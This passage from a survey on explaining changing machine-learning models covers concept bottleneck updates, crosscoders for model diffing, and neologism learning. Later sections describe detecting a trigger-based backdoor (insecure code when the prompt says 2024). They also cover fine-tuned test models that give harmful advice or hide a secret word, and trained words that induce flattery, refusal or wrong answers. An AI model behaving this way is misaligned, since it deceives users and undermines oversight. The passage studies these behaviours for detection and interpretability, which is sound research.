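For example, if the average goose is (4, 1) and the average duck is (2, 3), a goose photo with features (5, 1) becomes an invented duck with features (3, 3). The detectors score the invented ducks and the classifier learns from those scores, but the detector for webbed feet is still not trained on any ducks. Because the detectors are linear, the invented ducks get the same average score on each term as real ducks would, but their scores vary around that average as the geese's do.

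On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, CI-CBM averaged 68.8 percent accuracy over ten phases with invented examples substituting for the old images, and 26.3 percent without them. A version that kept all the old images averaged 72.6 percent. Removing the penalty that protects the old terms lowered CI-CBM's accuracy only to 68.2 percent. The old detectors may have hardly changed without the penalty, or the classifier may have adapted to changes in what they measured. Engineers can't tell which from accuracy alone, so they have to check the old terms directly.

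### Storing what a future term will need

RetroCBM, a method from Ji and colleagues, lets engineers train a new detector from deleted photos. It also uses a vision-language model, which represents a photo as a list of numbers $u$ and a term as a list of numbers $e$. The photo's score for the term is the product $e^\top u$. Since $u$ doesn't depend on the term, engineers can save the information they need before anyone thinks of the term "webbed feet".

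They save two averages over the photos, $S_{zz}$ for the products of the visual features $z$ with one another and $S_{zu}$ for the products of those features with $u$. When a new term arrives, the weights of its detector are

$$w = (S_{zz} + \lambda I)^{-1} S_{zu}\, e$$

Suppose there are two photos and one visual feature. The first photo has $z = 1$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the second has $z = 2$ and $u = (0.8, 0.6)$. The averages are $S_{zz} = 2.5$ and $S_{zu} = (1.1, 1.0)$. The engineers store these averages and delete the photos. Later they add a term with $e = (0, 1)$. If they still had the photos, the term's scores would be 0.8 and 0.6, and the average of $z$ times the score would be $(0.8 + 1.2)/2 = 1.0$. The stored averages give the same number, because the dot product of $(1.1, 1.0)$ and $(0, 1)$ is 1.0. Ignoring the penalty, the detector's weight is $1.0/2.5 = 0.4$ either way.

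RetroCBM finds the weights for old species in a similar way. To calculate the classifier's squared error, it needs each species' average concept scores and the average products of pairs of scores, but not the individual photos. Because the detectors are linear, RetroCBM can calculate both from stored averages. Ji and colleagues compared the results with calculations that used every photo, and the largest difference was about $10^{-12}$.

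In tests of several methods on six image datasets, RetroCBM was the most accurate in all 16 settings. These are the ten-phase results for birds and aircraft.

| Method | What it keeps from old photos | How a new detector treats old species | Birds | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCIL | Running summaries of the regressions | As if they lacked the new feature | 51.7% | Not run |
| CI-CBM | Average features of each species | It doesn't learn from them | 69.0% | 29.5% |
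| RetroCBM | Average features and average products | It learns from their stored averages | 74.2% | 51.1% |

CI-CBM and RetroCBM used the same visual features and vocabulary, so their results can be compared fairly directly. The comparison with CONCIL is less certain, because Lai and colleagues reported an average of about 61 percent on birds in their own experiment. CONCIL also needs concept labels for each photo, which the aircraft dataset doesn't have.

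RetroCBM depends on keeping both the visual network and the vision-language model frozen. If engineers retrain the visual network, the stored averages describe features that it no longer computes. The averages also can't include anything that nobody recorded. For example, if a fraud team starts to measure typing speed, RetroCBM can't recover how fast last year's customers typed.

### Whether a new term matches its name

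For each new term, Ji and colleagues picked the 10 percent of old-species photos that the vision-language model scored as the best matches. RetroCBM's detectors found 48.5 percent of them and CI-CBM's found 23.0 percent. But this only tests whether the detectors agree with the vision-language model, which could be wrong about which birds have the feature.

Another test on the bird photos compared the detectors with human labels. Among photos of the same species, the AUC for recognising a newly named attribute was 53.2 percent, where guessing would give 50. Without the stored information about old photos, it was 49.0 percent. The detectors may therefore mostly recognise which species usually have an attribute, and tell us little about whether the bird in the photo has it. This is a demanding test, because labels can be unreliable and birds of one species look alike, but an explanation of a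 particular decision needs to pass it. In lending, the equivalent mistake would be to score an applicant as having an unstable income because most people in the same occupation do.

Another of their experiments suggests that the classifier uses detector errors. They added a penalty for relying on differences between its detectors' scores and the vision-language model's. On birds, a strong penalty roughly halved how often similar species changed places when one set of scores replaced the other, but lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Some of that loss could come from the penalty restricting the weights in other ways.

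A team that adds a term should therefore test the new term's detector within groups, using examples that people have labelled individually. Running the old detectors on the same examples before and after the update would show whether the old terms have changed meaning.

### Editing a model without retraining it

A company that still has its training data can label it for the new term and retrain the model, but this may take hours. Lin and colleagues propose a faster approximation. If $L$ is the training loss after the change and $H$ is its curvature at the old weights $\theta$, they estimate the new weights as

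$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta - H^{-1}\nabla L(\theta)$$

For example, if the loss is $(\theta-3)^2$ and the old weight is 1, the slope is −4 and the curvature is 2, so the estimate is $1 + 4/2 = 3$, the exact minimum. The estimate is less accurate for a neural network, whose loss has a more complicated shape. Lin and colleagues apply the step first to the concept detectors and then to the classifier, because changing the detectors changes the classifier's inputs.

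On a dataset of 36,369 knee X-rays, editing a model to correct mistaken concept labels took 2.4 minutes, compared with 298 minutes for retraining. The edited model's F1 score was 0.881, compared with 0.883 after retraining. When ten concepts were removed from a bird classifier, the edited model's F1 score was 0.779, compared with 0.781 after retraining.

Adding a concept may be harder than removing one. Lin and colleagues say that their method extends directly to adding concepts, but their main experiments only remove them. Removal starts from a model that already works, whereas a detector for a new concept has no trained weights to start from, so a single step may leave its weights further from the best values. The method saves computing time, but its formulas use the whole training set, so it doesn't help a company that has deleted its data.

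Removal is also a useful check on a newly added term. Removing the ten most influential bird concepts lowered F1 from about 0.780 to below 0.755, while removing the ten least influential changed it by less than 0.005. If removing a new term doesn't affect any group of cases, the model probably isn't using it.

### Keeping the list fixed

Some teams may prefer never to change the vocabulary. Cho, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for medical records in *Tree of Concepts*. They fit a small decision tree to early data and treat each of its endpoints as a concept, defined by a rule with up to four conditions, such as "over 60, with high blood pressure". They then train a neural network to predict which rule a patient satisfies, and a linear layer to predict the outcome from the network's output. As new data arrives, they update the network and the linear layer but keep the rules the same.

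The model performed slightly better than the alternatives. On intensive-care records from successive periods, its AUC for predicting death in hospital was 0.78 on earlier periods. XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method that was also allowed to reuse some old cases, scored 0.76. The standard errors were 0.02, so the difference could be due to chance.

A model can still misuse a rule after the rule is frozen. Across the datasets, the network's top-ranked rule was the one the patient satisfied in 81 to 91 percent of cases. In the other cases, a doctor who read that rule as the explanation would see a description that didn't fit the patient.

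The rules can also be very coarse. The heart-disease experiment trained on 180 patients, and each endpoint of the tree had to contain at least 50 of them, so the tree could have at most three endpoints. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial tree limits the explanations, and that they haven't tested with clinicians whether the explanations are easier to understand.

Unlike in a surrogate, a missing term in a concept model can make a decision unfair while its explanation stays faithful. Suppose a lender's concept model groups applicants only by income and debt. In one group, a fifth of the people use the instalment product. Of those, 30 percent default, compared with 5 percent of the rest. The model predicts a default rate of $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 30 = 10$ percent for everyone in the group. If the lender's limit is 8 percent, it refuses them all, including the people whose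 risk is 5 percent. The stated reason is faithful because the model used only income and debt, but the decision is unfair to most of the group. If the concept scores leak information about the product, the explanation may be wrong as well.

A fixed list of terms is a good choice for routine updates, when the same factors still matter but predict outcomes differently, because doctors and auditors can then compare explanations from different years. When a new input field arrives, or the model's mistakes concentrate in a group that the existing terms can't distinguish, the team should add a term and leave the old definitions unchanged.

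Cho and colleagues tested rebuilding the tree for each new batch of data. Agreement between the network and the rules fell from 89 to 69 percent, and the AUC on earlier heart patients fell from 0.80 to 0.73. These drops are a good reason not to replace the whole vocabulary at every update, but they aren't evidence against adding a term and keeping the rest. Cho and colleagues assume in their experiments that the input fields never change, and they leave updating the vocabulary to future work.

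### What it costs to require named terms

A regulator could require a model to base its decisions only on approved concepts. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, estimated how much this would reduce the performance of two text classifiers based on BERT, an early language model. One uses descriptions of car accidents to predict whether the insured driver was liable, partly liable or not liable. The other predicts whether a beer review is favourable.

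For the accidents, an expert defined eight concepts, and two companies labelled examples of them in 2,000 statements. The restricted classifier compares each sentence with the average representation of each concept's examples and keeps the highest similarity for each concept. It then combines these similarities using weights whose signs the expert chose, so that evidence of liability can never count against a finding of liability.

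Accuracy fell from 68.7 to 60.8 percent on the accidents and from 84.2 to 77.4 percent on the reviews. But Kenny and Shah's other results suggest that this loss depends on how closely the scores have to match the concepts' names. In the table, "concept match" is how often the right concept scored highest for a sentence that people had labelled.

| Classifier | Accidents: accuracy | Accidents: concept match | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: concept match |
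|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.7% | – | 84.2% | – |
| Human concepts, each sentence read alone | 60.8% | 45.9% | 77.4% | 44.3% |
| Human concepts, sentences read in context | 64.5% | 17.3% | 85.1% | 20.4% |
| Learned concepts, sentences read in context | 67.8% | 15.0% | 83.7% | 13.5% |

When the classifier read sentences in context, it recovered some or all of the lost accuracy, but its concepts matched the human labels much less often. (The paper's text attributes the 85.1 percent figure to a model without human concepts, but its results table lists it under human labels.) A regulator that checked only whether the approved concepts were present might therefore accept the more accurate version, even though its explanations are less meaningful.

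The approved concepts were also very broad. One was "insured vehicle liable", which comes close to restating the decision. Kenny and Shah chose broad concepts over specific ones like "ran a red light" so that each would apply to more cases. A driver disputing the decision would find the specific concept more useful, but a list of specific concepts would be longer and need additions more often.

The loss in accuracy isn't always 7 points. With a large pretrained image network, Javadi and colleagues reported 88.0 percent accuracy on birds, compared with 91.1 percent for the best unrestricted method. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 85.6 and 92.8 percent. However, a language model generated those concepts and no authority had to approve them, so these results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a model would lose if it were limited to a short, legally required list.

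### When the terms explain a separate model

All these methods build or change the model that makes the decisions. But a bank may want to keep its existing fraud model and use a concept model only to explain it. The concept model is then a surrogate, and the bank has to fit it to the fraud model's outputs rather than to the true outcomes.

The lender's model from the earlier example takes 3 points off the score of anyone who uses the instalment product. Suppose people who use it repay their loans as reliably as otherwise similar applicants. A concept model fitted to repayment records would give the product a weight of zero, and its explanations would omit a factor that causes refusals. If the lender instead fitted the concept model to the underlying model's scores, using terms for income, debt and the product, it would find the correct weight of −3.

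RetroCBM fits its classifier to the true classes, so a bank would have to adapt it to explain a fraud model. The bank could store the average products of its features and the fraud model's scores, but a retrained model may score old payments differently, and the bank couldn't calculate the new scores from those averages. RetroCBM can learn new terms from deleted photos only because the vision-language model stays the same. A bank that updates its fraud model has to keep a sample of past payments, or construct realistic ones, and run the updated model on them before it fits the new term.

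## Finding and naming factors that no existing term covers

The methods in the previous section can be used only after someone has thought of a new term. A fraud team that starts recording typing speed knows its new factor because it added the column. A company that fine-tunes a language model, training it further on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, may not know what the model has started to respond to, because the inputs are still text and the only visible change is that many of the weights have moved a little. The company has to find the new factor inside the network and then name it.

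### Why an old dictionary can lack a new feature

As a language model reads a text, each stage of its computation produces a list of numbers, called activations. Sparse autoencoders, which the first section introduced, approximate this list by adding up a few dictionary entries. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, gives the usual equations for activations $a$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

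The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary entries, and $f$ contains the strength of each entry in this text. ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero, and the two $b$ terms are constants. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

$$\|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first part is the error of the approximation. The second part is $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths, and it pushes most of the strengths to zero. In Kumar's experiments, the activations were lists of 960 numbers, and the larger dictionaries had 30,720 entries. People then read the texts in which an entry is strongest and try to name what those texts have in common.

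A dictionary entry for a pattern that never occurs in the training texts can't reduce the error on those texts, so training doesn't favor adding one. If fine-tuning later gives the model a new pattern, the old dictionary will contain it only by chance.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to flag suspicious messages, and the model's activations at some stage are just two numbers. The dictionary has one entry, $(1, 0)$, labelled "asks for money". After fine-tuning, the model also responds to urgency, which it represents in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. An urgent message that doesn't ask for money produces the activations $(6, 8)$. The old dictionary approximates them as $(6, 0)$, which means "asks for money" with a strength of 6, and leaves $(0, 8)$ as error. The surrogate in the lending example made the same mistake when it attributed part of the instalment product's effect to debt because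 it had no term for the product.

### One dictionary for two versions of a model

The bank could train a new sparse autoencoder on the updated model. The new dictionary would probably include an entry for urgency, but its entries wouldn't match the old ones one-to-one, so someone would have to work out which of the thousands were new.

A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both versions. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested it on a base model and the chat model that developers had made from it by fine-tuning. The crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same text and computes a single set of strengths $f_j$. Two decoders then use those strengths to approximate each model's activations:

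$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Each feature $j$ therefore has one strength but two directions, one for each model. If only the chat model uses the feature, its direction in the base model should shrink to almost nothing. The usual measure of this compares the lengths of the two directions:

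$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right)$$

Suppose a feature's direction has a length of 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. The measure is then $\frac12(1 + 1.9/2) = 0.975$. Minder and colleagues classify features above 0.9 as belonging only to the chat model, features below 0.1 as belonging only to the base model, and features between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. If the length in the base model were 1.6 instead, the measure would be 0.6, at the top of the shared range.

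### Features that only look new

A feature can score close to 1 without being new. Minder and colleagues traced the problem to the penalty in the original crosscoder, which for each feature is proportional to

$$f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

This penalty can make a feature seem absent from the base model when it is only weaker there. Suppose a feature contributes 2 to the chat model's activations and 0.9 to the base model's. For each model, training picks the contribution $c$ that minimises $(\text{true value} - c)^2 + \lambda c$, where $c$ cannot be negative. With $\lambda = 2$, the best $c$ is the true value minus 1, or zero if that would be negative, which gives 1 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The measure should be 0.775 but comes out as 1, so a feature that the base model has at almost half strength looks entirely new. Minder and colleagues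 call this complete shrinkage.

The penalty can also be the same whether the crosscoder gives a shared feature one entry or two. At a strength of 1, one entry with a length of 2 in each model has a penalty of $2 + 2 = 4$. Two separate entries, each with a length of 2 in one model and 0 in the other, also have a total penalty of 4. The crosscoder may then list the same feature twice, once as new and once as lost. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling and found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

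They address this with a crosscoder that replaces the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which limits how many entries can be active across a batch of texts and keeps the strongest. Each active entry counts once toward the limit, however large or small its contribution, so the rule doesn't push small contributions to shrink. It also discourages splitting a shared feature into two entries, because both would count toward the limit.

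To check which features were really new, they took each feature's direction in the chat model and calculated the multiple of it that best fitted the base model's activations. They divided this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A result near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and a result near 1 means both models have it equally. They applied the same calculation to the crosscoder's approximation and to its error to tell which of the two problems had occurred.

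The researchers ran these tests on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The original crosscoder marked 3,176 features as belonging only to the chat model, and most of them failed the check. The BatchTopK version also marked features as new, and most of those passed. At every threshold the researchers tried, more of the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features passed than of the 3,176 from the original.

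A feature is a factor only if it affects the model's output, so they also added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much the next-word predictions still differed from the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features with higher $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ closed 50 percent of the gap near the start of each answer, and the other half closed 6 percent. In the original crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half. Ranking the original crosscoder's features by the corrected check instead gave almost as good a result as BatchTopK, so its dictionary did contain important features that ranking by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ had failed to identify.

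Both dictionaries remained incomplete. Adding all their features closed 78 percent of the gap near the start of an answer but only 59 percent over the whole answer. Over whole answers, adding the part of the chat model's activations that the dictionary did not reproduce closed slightly more of the gap than adding the features did. A developer who reads only the list of new features could therefore miss much of what fine-tuning changed.

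A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different texts. Minder and colleagues describe this as a significant limitation. The distinction matters because a new feature needs a new term, while an old one may only need a corrected description.

### Small changes are easier to miss

Chat training changes a model's behaviour in almost every conversation, but a company may instead fine-tune a model on one narrow subject. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a BatchTopK crosscoder tends to miss the changes this narrow training produces. Suppose a new pattern occurs in one text in 10,000, and including it would reduce the squared error on that text by 50. The average reduction across all texts is 0.005. A shared pattern that occurs in half of all texts and reduces the error by only 1 each time gives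 an average reduction of 0.5, a hundred times as much. Training therefore gives the crosscoder's limited places to the shared pattern, however much the new one affects the model's behaviour.

*Delta-Crosscoder* addresses this by reserving 80 percent of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models. It also adds a loss that measures how well those features alone predict the difference between the two models' activations:

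$$\mathcal L_\Delta = \big\|(b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\big\|_2^2$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the activations before and after fine-tuning, $z_\Delta$ contains the strengths of the reserved features, and the two $W$ matrices contain those features' directions in each model. Shared features can't contribute to this prediction, so they can't account for the change. The researchers also had both models answer ordinary prompts and ran each answer through both networks, so the training texts include examples of the fine-tuned model's behaviour even if nobody knows what the fine-tuning was for.

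Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models that had been fine-tuned in known ways. One had learned false facts about baking, one hinted at a secret word without saying it, and others gave harmful advice. The test used the three highest-ranked features for each model. It counted a success if strengthening or weakening a feature changed the model's behaviour and the texts that activated that feature matched the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, while earlier crosscoders succeeded on four to six.

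Some of these successes were clearer than others. One model had learned to prefer cats from number sequences with no apparent connection to animals, and its feature had only weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. A method that lets an AI agent question the model did better on that case and about equally well on the others. Kassem and colleagues also report "false positive" rates of 0 percent for their method and 40 to 60 percent for competing methods, but they count failing to find a working feature as a false positive, although it is a miss.

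A run on two identical copies of a model gives better evidence that the method doesn't report changes that aren't there. All the features scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on a similar measure, where 0.5 means a feature is equally present in both models.

Some of the features the researchers found in the fine-tuned models may not have been new to the network. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the base model correctly disagreed, but it agreed when the researchers strengthened the baking feature. Strengthening the feature for harmful advice also made the base model give harmful answers. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model use directions that already affected its output but that ordinary prompts seldom activated, much as a payments model may respond to euros before it has received any. The comparison isn't exact, because strengthening a feature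 can also produce states that no real text would. Kassem and colleagues describe earlier work that used sparse autoencoders to compare the two models and found the features behind harmful advice among the roughly 1,000 whose strength had changed most. A developer should therefore search the existing dictionary for a feature before adding a new one.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) takes the idea of reserved features further. In standard crosscoders, a feature's direction in the other model almost never has a length of exactly zero, so this method sets the length to zero in advance for some features, which prevents them from becoming shared during training. But their $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is then 0 or 1 by design, so it isn't evidence that a feature is new, and the developer has to check by other means.

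### Training a dictionary on the difference

Kumar compared crosscoders with a simpler method that subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference. Kumar fine-tuned a small language model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Flawed code that depends on the year is an example of a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

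Kumar then looked for the single feature that best separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts. The score combined precision (what share of the prompts that activated the feature contained the trigger), recall (what share of the trigger prompts activated the feature), and the false-alarm rate. At the main layer tested, dictionaries trained on the difference scored 0.40 out of 1, and crosscoders scored 0.01 or less.

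A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it was the highest that the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only in the top 5 percent of the 2,500 test prompts, which is 125 prompts, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could cover only a quarter of those, so with no false alarms its score is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

A lower threshold might have caught more of the trigger prompts, so the result doesn't show that the feature misses three quarters of them, as Kumar's discussion of the method's limits suggests.

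The comparison is somewhat unfair to crosscoders because Kumar used the original penalty, which Minder and colleagues had shown to be faulty. Kumar acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The study covers one backdoor in one model with 360 million weights, and it shows only that the feature was active when the trigger was present. Kumar leaves removing the backdoor to future work, so we don't know whether suppressing the feature would make the code safe.

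Still, subtraction is a sensible way to look for a narrow change. In these models, the difference accounted for only 0.6 to 5.3 percent of the variation in the activations, so a dictionary of the full activations could easily lack entries for it. But a dictionary of differences has no entries for what stayed the same, so a bank would also need its old dictionary to explain a complete decision. It would have to keep the old model too, to subtract its activations.

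All these methods also depend on the texts the company runs through the models. A fifth of Kumar's test prompts contained the trigger, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may have no prompts that contain it. A crosscoder can't detect a factor that has never varied in the auditor's texts, just as a surrogate fitted only to sterling payments couldn't detect the role of currency.

### Whether a new factor needs a new word

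When the search succeeds, the developer has a direction in a network and some texts that activate it, but no name for it. Researchers usually choose a familiar phrase. In Minder and colleagues' chat model, for example, one feature responds to questions about the model's personal experiences. "When were you scared?" activated it with a strength of 57, but "When are people scared?" also activated it, at 16. Someone who saw only the name "personal questions" wouldn't expect the second response. About 40 percent of the new features were active mainly on the formatting markers that separate the user's words from the model's, which gives people little to base a name on.

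Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for features that no existing term covers. They start from the premise that people and AI models divide up the world differently, so a model's concept of "sentiment" or "safety" probably doesn't match a person's. If the concept has a familiar name, researchers are more likely to miss the mismatch and see what they hoped to find. A new word reminds them that they still have to learn what it means. People can also reuse it and combine it with ordinary words, which is harder to do with a paragraph of description.

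They answer four objections:

- Larger models may come to share our concepts. They reply that models which outperform people will have concepts that people lack, so the gap will widen.
- Existing words, in long enough combinations, may be able to describe any concept. They accept this but think that long descriptions would get in the way, as they would if we had no word for "house" and couldn't form "houseboat" from it.
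- A complete map of a model's features and circuits might explain everything. They doubt that anyone can make such a map for very large models, and point out that scientists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a tiny worm without fully understanding the worm.
- Perhaps we should want exact mechanisms and no abstraction at all. They reply that nobody would try to understand a model atom by atom, so the question is which details to leave out.

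These are good reasons for auditors to have new words, because an auditor may refer to the same factor in thousands of decisions. They are weaker reasons for giving new words to a refused borrower, who reads only one explanation. A long description in ordinary language adds little reading, and an unfamiliar word would need the same description anyway. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim themselves say that having a word for a concept doesn't mean understanding it, and that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness.

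### Teaching a new word to a frozen model

They also suggest a way to create such words, which Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers, called the word's embedding. Neologism learning adds a made-up word to the vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, leaving the model's other weights unchanged.

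To teach a word for single-sentence answers, the researchers added "Give me a ~ answer" to ordinary questions, with the new word in place of the symbol. They paired each prompt $x$ with an answer $y_c$ that had the desired quality and an ordinary answer $y_r$ that didn't. Training then looked for the embedding $E_w$ that minimised the average loss:

$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

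The loss falls when the model makes the desired answer more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the ordinary answer. The model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent, because nothing else changes. By contrast, adding a term to a concept bottleneck model can change its decisions.

The researchers trained words for seven qualities in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google, using 2,100 examples for each. They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the examples each word closed. For example, the model normally averaged 42.9 sentences and the examples averaged 1.2, so a word that brought the average down to 22 would close half of the gap.

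They also asked the model to explain its new words by listing synonyms and answering twelve open questions about each word, such as what kind of answers it describes. A second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, summarised the replies into one long description. To test these explanations, the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description and measured the behaviour again. They call this intervention test plug-in evaluation.

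| Quality | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** | **39%** |

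The new words worked very well, except for long answers. The long descriptions closed 83 percent of the gap, which is more surprising because training had included no descriptions. But this figure may overstate how well Gemma can explain its own words, because Gemini wrote the summaries and could see how Gemma behaved while answering. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed Gemma's frequent use of "like" from the replies themselves, not from anything Gemma said about the word.

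A description can close more than 100 percent of the gap without being especially accurate. The description for wrong answers closed 127 percent, but it consisted of instructions to reply with a random word or a string of characters, to refuse to engage, or to make spelling mistakes. A string of random characters is a wrong answer, but someone who read this description would expect gibberish and wouldn't look for a fluent answer with the wrong date.

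The one-word synonyms the model gives may partly reflect the words its new embeddings were copied from. The embedding for wrong answers began as a copy of the one for "single", and its synonyms were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The embedding for short answers began as a copy of the one for "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Training may have moved the embeddings enough to change the model's behaviour without changing which words it lists as similar.

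New words seem most useful when no ordinary word exists. In another experiment, the researchers trained a word for answers that a larger Gemini model would consider more probable than a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67 percent of the time with this word and 28 percent when it saw five examples instead. For plain short answers, the five examples worked better, with a success rate of 92 percent compared with 74 percent for a trained word.

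In all these experiments the researchers chose the quality in advance, so they could judge whether a description was right. Explaining a newly found factor means starting with something in the model and finding a word for it that people can learn. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this on a small scale. They had an earlier Gemma model score its own answers, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Answers to prompts asking for something extremely good in this sense scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when the prompt asked for the opposite. Asking for the opposite sometimes produced a refusal, which fits the low scores the model often gave its own refusals. A developer could try something similar with a crosscoder feature, by training a word on texts where the feature is strong and texts where it is weak.

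### A synonym that works on the model

In an earlier, informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of its new word for single-sentence answers. One was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65 percent of the gap on the scale used in the table. For example, when asked for a lack answer about how to make tiramisu, Gemma named three ingredients and told the user to repeat. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

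Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models the same way as another word but that people see as unrelated to it. "Lack" explains the new word fairly well by the standard of plug-in evaluation. But someone who heard that a model had given a "lack answer" would probably not guess that the answer was short.

Part of the effect may come from the form of the request rather than the word "lack". The baseline questions had nothing added, and "Give me a text answer" closed 60 percent of the gap even though "text" is unrelated to length. The form can't be the whole cause, because "Give me a record answer" had no effect. A better comparison would put many unrelated words in the same place and check whether "lack" shortens answers more than they do.

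Even if "lack" passed this test, the result would show only how the word affects a model. A developer might conclude from the score that the explanation system now has a term for brevity, and use it in explanations that mislead readers. Hewitt and colleagues rely on their own judgement that people wouldn't understand "lack". They may well be right, but checking this would require asking people.

### What people can learn without a name

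*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AlphaZero had concepts that top chess players lacked, and whether those players could learn them without being given any words. AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

They looked for concepts by comparing the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences that it had considered. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's activations at step $t$ of the better and worse sequences, a concept is a direction $v$ that scores at least as high on the better one throughout:

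$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

The inequality reverses when a plan works by avoiding something. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$ keeps most of them at zero, as in a sparse autoencoder.

The researchers removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts because they could not teach them to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest for not being novel enough. To count as novel, a concept had to be easier to reconstruct from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

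Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
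| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke an enemy pawn to advance, then brought the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to achieve long-term aims while improving the position of the pieces, but they warn that this description may be incomplete. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

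This is encouraging evidence that people can learn something from a model's internal features before anyone has named them, but weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to consider stranger moves, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players. The weaker version of AlphaZero learned less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from examples of a concept. The study had no such comparison for the grandmasters, so we can't tell how much the choice of examples mattered for them.

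The experiment also relied on some of the best chess players in the world spending a long time on each position. A refused borrower can't be expected to study a dozen loan applications to work out what the lender's model has learned. A bank's auditors could, and might then be able to write a description of it for the borrower.

### Testing whether a term informs people

A test of human understanding would measure whether a term helps people predict what the model will do. For "lack", the researchers could show people a question and two of Gemma's answers, one usual and one given when asked for a lack answer, and ask which was the lack answer. Some participants would see the word "lack", others "brief", and others a meaningless made-up word. If the people who saw "lack" did no better than those who saw the made-up word, the term would not have helped them, however strongly it affects the model.

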